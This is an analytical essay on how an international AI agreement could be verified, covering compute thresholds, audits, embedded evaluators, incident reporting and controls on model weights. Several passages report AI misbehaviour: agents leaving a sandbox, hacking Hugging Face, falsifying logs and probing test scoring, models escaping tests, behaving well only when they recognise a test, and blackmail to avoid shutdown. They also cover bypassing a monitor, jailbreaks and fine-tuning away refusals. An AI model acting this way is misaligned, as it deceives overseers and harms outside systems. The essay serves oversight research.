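Developers increasingly add abilities after a model's initial training run, through reinforcement learning and other further training, so the total training compute depends on what the rule counts. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and another improves it with 4 × 10^25. The resulting model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, but neither company exceeded that threshold by itself. California's law counts a developer's later training towards the total, and a treaty would need a similar rule that also covered training by several companies.

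Epoch AI found that OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 was still the more capable model, largely because of the training that followed its main run. A rule that ranked models only by training computation would have put the weaker model under closer scrutiny. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's later models to need more computation again.

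A finished model can also gain abilities by spending extra computing time reasoning about hard questions. That time would appear under inference in the account above, and it counts towards none of these thresholds.

Better algorithms weaken thresholds further. If the estimated threefold yearly gain in efficiency continues:

computation needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ 3^t

After two years, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 1.1 × 10^25, and after four years about 1.2 × 10^24. The 100-day run that needed 29,000 H100s would then need about 360, which would fit in four shipping containers. Better chips would reduce the number of chips needed further.

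### Filters, falling thresholds and limits on capacity

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold can serve as a first filter to determine which developers must give notice and submit their models to tests. It may miss some models that deserve attention, but it spares thousands of small developers from inspections. Baker and colleagues accept that limiting computation cannot keep a given ability out of reach forever. They think verification should concentrate on the newest and most capable models, so that governments can learn what these models can do and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

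A fixed threshold works better for a duty to give notice than for a ban. The newest models will probably still need large runs, so the threshold would still catch most of them. A ban is supposed to keep certain abilities from appearing anywhere, so it fails once someone can reach them with a run below the threshold.

The parties could also lower the threshold as algorithms improve. To keep up with a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut it by two thirds every year, which would be impractical if every state had to ratify each change. A technical committee that could adjust it would be quicker. But a lower threshold covers more developers and smaller sites and requires more precise accounts. To rule out a hidden run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP at the site in the example, inspectors would have to reduce the unexplained share from 7% to less than 4%.

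Another approach is to limit the total computing capacity of a company or a state, whatever it does with the chips. At 40% of peak, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year, which would have to cover the main training run, later training and inference. Inspectors would mostly need to count chips. However, a company would have to choose between training models and serving customers, even if both were harmless. Better algorithms would weaken this limit too. Baker and colleagues mention that restricting chip production and expensive experiments with new algorithms could slow algorithmic progress, but they describe this as costly.

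### Daley's feedback loop

A lower threshold requires more precise accounts, which require more data from inside the data centre. Daley argues that such demands can escalate. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to call for stricter checks. Those would need more access, which makes the inspected government more afraid of espionage.

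Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between assurance and secrecy in older treaties, and Daley thinks AI makes it worse. Software that is better at detecting a hidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from the same records. Routine reports, taken together, might reveal how often a laboratory starts experiments or how reliable a country's chip supply is. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn in ten years from data stored today. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already warned that new technology can make arms control harder if it helps spies as much as inspectors.

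Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. The checks should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The covers on warheads during New START inspections were a simple example. The equivalent for AI would be a secure computing centre where the inspected state controls everything that leaves the building, while the inspectors make sure nobody tampers with the machines.

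Such a centre could protect the models themselves very well. If it released one yes-or-no answer a day, inspectors would receive 365 bits a year, far too few to reconstruct a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, which contains 16 trillion bits. But 365 bits could easily be enough to show when a laboratory's training runs began and ended, so limiting the amount of information released does not by itself make it harmless.

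Cryptographers have a stricter technique, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. It suits claims that a computer can settle, such as the number of operations in a run. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) is about checking AI systems' answers, not their training, but the limit it describes would also apply here. Some claims depend on an outside judgement or a laboratory measurement, and earlier research had found limits on how quickly anyone can check computations that rely on these, even with no secrets to protect. The claim that a model could not help someone build a weapon may well be of this kind.

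According to Daley, recent work has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Confidential checks also don't stop a rival from learning things through satellites, job advertisements or spies. Governments would still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and two that agreed on every figure in the account above could disagree about whether 1.7 million unexplained chip-hours are too many.

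The argument for the feedback loop rests on the history of nuclear talks, and no one has measured the effect in AI. Governments have sometimes stopped the loop by accepting less than they first demanded, as the United States did over medium-range missiles in 1987. Daley thinks it can be slowed. He wants experts from rival countries to test the methods together before negotiators take fixed positions, measuring both what each method detects and what it gives away. Scientists spent two decades doing this with methods for detecting nuclear tests, and the 1996 treaty that bans all such tests used their work. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial ones.

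## Oversight inside AI developers

Before release, usually only the developer knows what a model can do and how its own staff use it. Two governments could agree on every chip-hour in a compute account and still not know whether the finished model can break into a bank. There are few developers to watch, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. But the developer also has the most to lose from sharing what it knows, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust what it reports and how much access to ask for.

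### Regulating the company rather than the model

Most laws on frontier AI target models based on the amount of computation used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose targeting companies instead. In their example, the rules would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what the rules should require, which could range from publishing basic safety information to constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

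One of their reasons is that training compute has become a poor guide to ability and is increasingly hard to define. Lawmakers could base the rules on dangerous abilities instead, but then a developer could stay outside the rules by not looking for such abilities, and would risk coming under them if it looked.

Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A rival state might steal a poorly guarded algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might run dozens of small models together, or keep a powerful one to itself and use it to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they monitor the bank itself because its products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside it.

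A developer could try to avoid oversight by dividing its research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers such a split would be obvious. That is convincing within one country, but a foreign government would have to trust courts and accountants in the developer's country to apply the test, and it might have no way to check the budget of a military laboratory.

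Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to companies far below the trigger. But they think the largest developers would still need their own rules because the most advanced systems would carry distinctive risks.

A company below the $1 billion trigger could probably complete several training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year, even after paying its researchers. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would rent 500 million hours on H100s, enough for about 7 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak performance. An agreement that required notice of each such run would therefore need a compute threshold as well.

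California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the two approaches by placing its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model above its compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. This spares small firms those duties, but it could miss a well-funded new developer that has no sales.

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois legislators have taken up a bill on the subject, SB 315. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, warns that legal definitions of a frontier model may diverge further. For example, the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself, while SB 53 only requires a yearly reassessment. Parties to a treaty would need one definition and one procedure for changing it.

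### Published frameworks and reports to regulators

Outsiders can learn what a developer knows in several ways. The table runs from the shallowest access to the deepest.

| | What outsiders see | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published safety framework** | The developer's own rules | Before a release, and when the rules change | Criticise, or in California sue if the developer breaks its rules |
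| **Report to a regulator** | Risk assessments and incidents | Around a release, or days after someone discovers an incident | Ask for more, fine the company |
| **Outside audit** | Internal documents and answers from staff | Usually after the developer has written its own assessment | Publish a disagreement |
| **Capability test** | The model's answers and actions | Usually shortly before release | Warn the developer or the public |
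| **Evaluators inside the company** | Training, internal use and conversations with staff | Throughout development, if the company keeps its promise | Publish findings, with some redactions |

A safety framework sets out which abilities a developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it. ARI, an American advocacy group, says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its commitments within the past two years, and that no law requires their safety practices to be adequate. The blogger thezvi relays one critic's complaint in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's latest framework abandons the company's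 commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks.

Regulators get more information about AI developers than the public does. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for "systemic risk". It must also test the model, reduce the risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can demand documents, examine the model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

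SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from such use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they achieve little if the developer doesn't notice it.

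### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they regained access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that the attack involved more than 17,000 actions in a single weekend and that Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement.

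OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If SB 53's 15-day reporting limit had run from 20 July, California might not have received a report until 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began.

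OpenAI might not have had to file a report. Because the attack injured nobody, the duty would probably have depended on the part of the law's definition that covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. That looks like deception, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge how much it raised the risk.

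Other incidents also took time to emerge. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had got out of misconfigured tests and into the systems of three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests as far back as April. In early August, OpenAI (2026) said two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test.

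Australia's government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes the hacking of an Australian government website in a series of admissions that followed the Hugging Face disclosure. None of the American or European reporting duties above would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. An international agreement could fill this gap by requiring a developer's home government to warn any country whose systems the developer's models have entered.

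In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet, but the lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents, which an outside evaluator cannot do.

Once outsiders had access, they learned a good deal about the Hugging Face attack. In a report of August 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack was aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that METR proposes to investigate such incidents by reading the agents'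 transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour.

This is much more than a foreign government could learn alone. Hugging Face could see what the attackers did on its own machines, but OpenAI had the evidence of how the agents had planned it. An investigator who depends on a company for records also needs a way to check whether the records are complete, especially if the agents may have altered them.

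### What an outside audit can add

Outside reviewers can audit an AI developer before an accident happens. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Anthropic chose most of what METR saw, however, so a company that wanted to mislead the reviewers could have done so.

Auditors can find weaknesses even in an honest company's reasoning. METR (2026) concluded in May that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that speeds up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how people used the company's model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, in part because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Weak reasoning does not necessarily mean high risk. According to thezvi's summary,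 METR has questioned the methods of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.

Auditors can also attack a company's safeguards directly. In October, METR (2026) described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

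Neither review gave the auditors power to order a change. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump presented in September 2026, doesn't give auditors that power either. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the document. They made a voluntary promise to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

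An article in Lawfare discusses a stronger arrangement, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. According to the article, the executive branch is considering such an organisation. It could make audits compulsory, though critics fear that the industry would control it.

### When a model recognises a test

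A capability test gives a model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and scores the results. Evaluators can run one without seeing the training data or the company's records, so a test exposes fewer secrets than an audit. But the company must still give them access to the model early enough for the results to be useful.

The UK AI Security Institute has had trouble both testing the final version of a model and getting access before release. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites Financial Times sources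 as saying that Anthropic declined in September to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A rival of the United States would presumably find access harder to get than Britain, a close ally.

A test can also miss problems that appear only in longer or messier work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work for long periods. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results mean much outside the test setting.

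Models can make this worse by recognising that they are in a test, for example because the scenario is too tidy or a document looks invented. A model that has learned to please its scorer then has a reason to behave well in the test but not elsewhere. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Apollo and OpenAI also found that models can increasingly favour the scorer's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

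A simple model shows the effect on a test. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test:

rate of bad behaviour in tests = rate in real use × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 1,000 tests, evaluators could expect to see about ten failures. If it recognised 90% of them, they could expect to see one, with a 37% chance of seeing none. The 1% and 90% figures are invented, and evaluators usually don't know the real values.

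Car emissions testing provides a precedent. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Researchers became suspicious after measuring exhaust on the road, and the company admitted the deception in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A state that wanted to cheat could also train a model to recognise them.

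Tests can also exaggerate danger. In 2025, the UK institute criticised tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developer. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the institute's complaints about anecdotal evidence and missing control conditions. In one well-known experiment, a Claude model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's other options until it happened. The experiment showed that blackmail was possible, but gave little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

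Records of ordinary use are better evidence on that point because a model is less likely to treat real work as a test. Before release, those records exist only inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which says the evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and study training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same.

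Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its talks, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

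Anthropic has since carried out much of its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction.

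Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six evaluators are doing.

Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting company, is also an evaluator, but Anthropic will pay for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should assess it.

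OpenAI's version is narrower than Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four assessors:

- Apollo Research, which studies scheming, has six people at the company for four months. They are examining whether models try to undermine their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
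- Transluce, a nonprofit, is reviewing OpenAI's own safety tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of this pilot as six weeks.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access is nothing like an employee's. They cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a central part of Amodei's pledge. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.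 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

That last right would be valuable in a treaty, because a foreign government can't judge how much weight to give a favourable report unless it knows what the evaluators asked for and didn't get.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Gyges thinks it fails because bank examiners have legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges made this argument a month before the six evaluators started work, and METR had already published criticism of Anthropic. But a voluntary scheme gives evaluators no power to stop a training run.

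A state that had agreed to monitoring could supply the missing authority. It could require its developers to admit evaluators, stop companies from choosing their own evaluators, and make it an offence to withhold records.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Three of the six layers of checks that Baker and colleagues proposed depend on people, who can reveal things that never reach an official record.

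The chance that a whistleblower reveals a breach depends on how many people know about it and how willing they are to speak. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If a government frightens them enough to reduce each person's chance to 0.01%, the chance of at least one report falls to 2%.

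Even legal disclosure can be risky for the employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

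Whistleblowers face much greater danger when the secret belongs to a state. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. An engineer in China who told a foreign inspector about an undeclared data centre could face an espionage charge, and so could an American who disclosed a classified project. An agreement could require each party to exempt reports to a joint body from its secrecy laws, but employees might not trust the exemption.

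Defectors avoid some of this danger by leaving. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet laboratory, went to Britain in 1989 and gave Western governments their first detailed account of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Defectors can also lie, as an Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball did when he invented mobile weapons laboratories. The United States used his story in its case for war in 2003.

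Interviews let inspectors choose their witnesses. They can ask several engineers separately how long a training run took and compare the answers with the power records. The UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists in private, but in January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that the 11 people his team had asked in Baghdad would speak only with an official present. OpenAI selects which staff may talk to Apollo, which is a far milder restriction but also leaves the inspected party in control of the witnesses.

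Intelligence services can monitor AI developers without permission, by intercepting messages or recruiting people inside a laboratory. They may not be able to share what they find without exposing the source, and other parties to an agreement would then have to take any accusation on trust. Their work also adds to the fear that inspectors are spies.

### What could cross a border

Anyone in any country can already read published frameworks. Incident reports could also be shared across borders, because they can be short and need not describe how a model works. Governments could exchange the conclusions of audits by their own evaluators, and a list of what the evaluators could not check.

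Capability tests are harder to share. Secure computers could let a foreign tester run a model without copying it, but the results would still show a rival what the model can do. The test questions can also be secret, because a government that shared a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon would give away some of what it knows about building one.

Foreign evaluators inside a laboratory seem the least likely form of oversight. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models even from METR, an American nonprofit that it chose. A Chinese evaluator at Anthropic, or an American one at Huawei, would look like a spy to the host government, whatever the treaty allowed. Each country would probably have to place its own evaluators in its own companies, and the other country would be unsure how freely they could report.

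So far, the United States and China have agreed on a much more modest step, keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They reached that agreement in 2024. At a meeting in Switzerland earlier that year, Chinese officials had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Interest in talks revived in 2026 after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

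In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' statements, which agree on the substance but use different names for the technology, since President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not give a starting date or explain which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

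The purpose of the US-China alert channel was a little clearer by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The channel was still in development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

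Specialists who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's.

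Triolo also said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. If Hugging Face had been Chinese, the United States could not have explained the attack before 20 July, when OpenAI worked out what had happened. China would have seen hundreds of programs on American computers attack one of its companies over three days, then waited another week for an explanation, and it might reasonably have suspected the American government.

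The channel could make such a misunderstanding less dangerous, but it has no announced way to check what the other side says. A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. To support an honest explanation, the United States would need to show China something like METR's findings, and China would need a reason to believe the investigators had seen everything.

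## Model release and use

Outsiders can observe a release without permission. A developer that wants customers has to announce its model, so the date and the developer's name are public. A foreign regulator can usually open an account and test the model. However, OpenAI and Anthropic refuse customers in China, so a Chinese agency would need a middleman.

A state also controls access to its own market, so it can bar a foreign developer from selling to local customers even though it cannot search the developer's laboratory. Similarly, any port could detain a tanker that lacked segregated ballast tanks, wherever the owner had registered it.

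### A service, a licence or a file

The power to restrict a model after release depends on who holds its weights.

| | Service run by the developer | Weights licensed to partners | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the weights?** | The developer and its cloud provider | A known list of companies | Anyone who downloaded them |
| **Who has records of use?** | The developer | Each partner | Whoever runs a copy, if they keep any |
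| **Who can withdraw the model?** | The developer, within hours | Each partner, if it honours the contract | Nobody |

A developer can change a service for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, and found that the new version flattered people excessively. Three days later it began restoring the old version, and users didn't have to do anything. A regulator can use the same control by requiring the developer to block certain requests, check the identity of customers who want risky features, keep logs, or switch the service off in one country.

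Licensing a model puts its weights on machines that belong to someone else. A regulator could ask for a list of the licensees, the location of each copy and proof of good security. It could also order the licensees to delete their copies, but it could not be sure that none remained. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral was also leaked online, by an employee of one of its early customers.

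### Market access in the EU and China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Besides demanding documents and imposing fines, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A case could go like this:

1. A panel of independent scientists warns the Commission about a model, or the Commission notices a problem itself.
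2. The Commission asks the developer for documents. If these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model, either as a customer would use it or with access to the source code.
3. It can hold talks with the developer, which may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
4. If that fails, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the EU market, and fine a developer that refuses.

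The Commission does not appear to have restricted any model in this way yet. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Italy's privacy regulator has used a similar power under data-protection law. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. In January 2025 the regulator acted against DeepSeek, whose app had disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights.

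China checks generative AI services before they launch. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that a company's duties depend on whether it offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to pass a security assessment and file details of the service with the authorities before launch. Regulators can examine the training data, the labels people added to it, and the algorithms. After launch, the company must also police content, protect users and label what the AI generates.

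The assessments have numerical pass marks. Under a 2024 technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. Many of the forbidden topics are political, so a foreign government can learn little from a pass about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers dangers closer to those in the draft treaties. According to Zhao, it includes models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. However, the framework is guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no right to stay in a laboratory during training.

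China uses these powers often. Its internet regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products, some of which lacked a filing or could digitally undress people in photographs. It can also have foreign services blocked.

The power to exclude developers from a market is weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The leading American developers don't sell in mainland China, so a Chinese threat to exclude them would cost them almost nothing, and Chinese developers earn relatively little from services in the United States. The EU has few frontier developers, but developers from both countries want access to its market. An agreement could strengthen the threat of exclusion by having all its members refuse models from any developer that had broken the rules,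 as members of the Montreal Protocol refused CFCs from non-members. That would put pressure on companies that need foreign customers, but not on military laboratories.

### Why control ends at publication

A published model is a set of files. DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, has 671 billion weights of about one byte each, so it takes up about 671 gigabytes. Anyone with a connection of one gigabit per second could download it in about an hour and a half. A government could order Hugging Face and similar sites to remove a model, but this would not affect existing copies. People can also share the files directly with one another. For example, Mistral released its first model through a file-sharing link that needed no central website.

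Running such a model takes far less hardware than training it. A single server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, more than enough to hold R1. The server has about as much computing power as eight H100s, so it would fall below even the strictest draft treaty's limit of 16.

The new owner can also remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish retrained the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 in this way, using one GPU and a budget of less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests.

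Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model seems to last longer than teaching it to refuse. In 2025 a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute removed texts on biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. But the model was small, with about 7 billion weights, and it could still use dangerous information that a user put in the question.

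An agreement would therefore have to apply before a model's weights are published. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking. It published the models after concluding that even these versions fell short of its "high" risk level. A regulator could require the same test and repeat it, but would need to be cautious about the result, because someone may later find a better way to bring out a dangerous ability and the developer will have no way to respond.

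China's filing system does not clearly cover open-weight releases, since, as Zhao notes in The Indian Express, simply releasing weights may not count as providing a service to the public. If China agreed to limits on publication, it would probably need a new duty for the developers themselves. China has relatively few developers of leading open-weight models, so this duty would be fairly easy to supervise. But limiting publication would make it harder for small companies and poorer countries to use AI without depending on an American or Chinese service, and for independent researchers to study how the models work.

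### How long a restriction on closed models lasts

A government's restriction on a closed model loses much of its value once someone publishes an equally capable open one. Estimates of how long this takes vary. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average gap at about three months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months that December.

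Developers of both kinds have released much stronger models since, so the gap may have changed. The gap in a particular skill, such as hacking, may also differ from the gap in general ability. Open models can do better on public benchmarks than in ordinary work, in which case the practical gap would be longer than the scores suggest.

Even the longer estimates leave regulators little time:

useful life of a restriction = gap between closed and open models − time taken to impose it

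A regulator might need three months to investigate a closed model and order its withdrawal. If open models are eight months behind closed ones, the order would keep that level of ability off the market for five months. If they are only three months behind, an open model would catch up on the day of the order. A restriction imposed before release would be effective for the whole gap, which is an advantage of China's approach.

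Keeping a new ability out of general use for a few months could still help if defenders used the time well, for example by repairing the software flaws that a new model can find. To keep it out for years, an agreement would also have to cover open models and include every country with a developer able to build one, because a single open release from outside the agreement would end the restriction everywhere.

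### The American control on exporting weights

In January 2025, the United States tried to control model weights themselves through the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that the rule exempted all open-weight models, as well as any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

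That exemption was sensible, because nobody gains from requiring a licence for a model weaker than one anyone can download for free. But it meant the control could cover only closed models that were more capable than the best open ones. If open models were three months behind, a typical closed model would have stopped being covered after about three months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) would have controlled weights that a foreign company produced abroad with controlled American chips, as well as later modified versions. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could have sent weights abroad without a licence if the facility storing them met security standards and was outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A cloud provider helping a company from elsewhere train a model above the threshold was supposed to ask whether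 the customer planned to export the weights.

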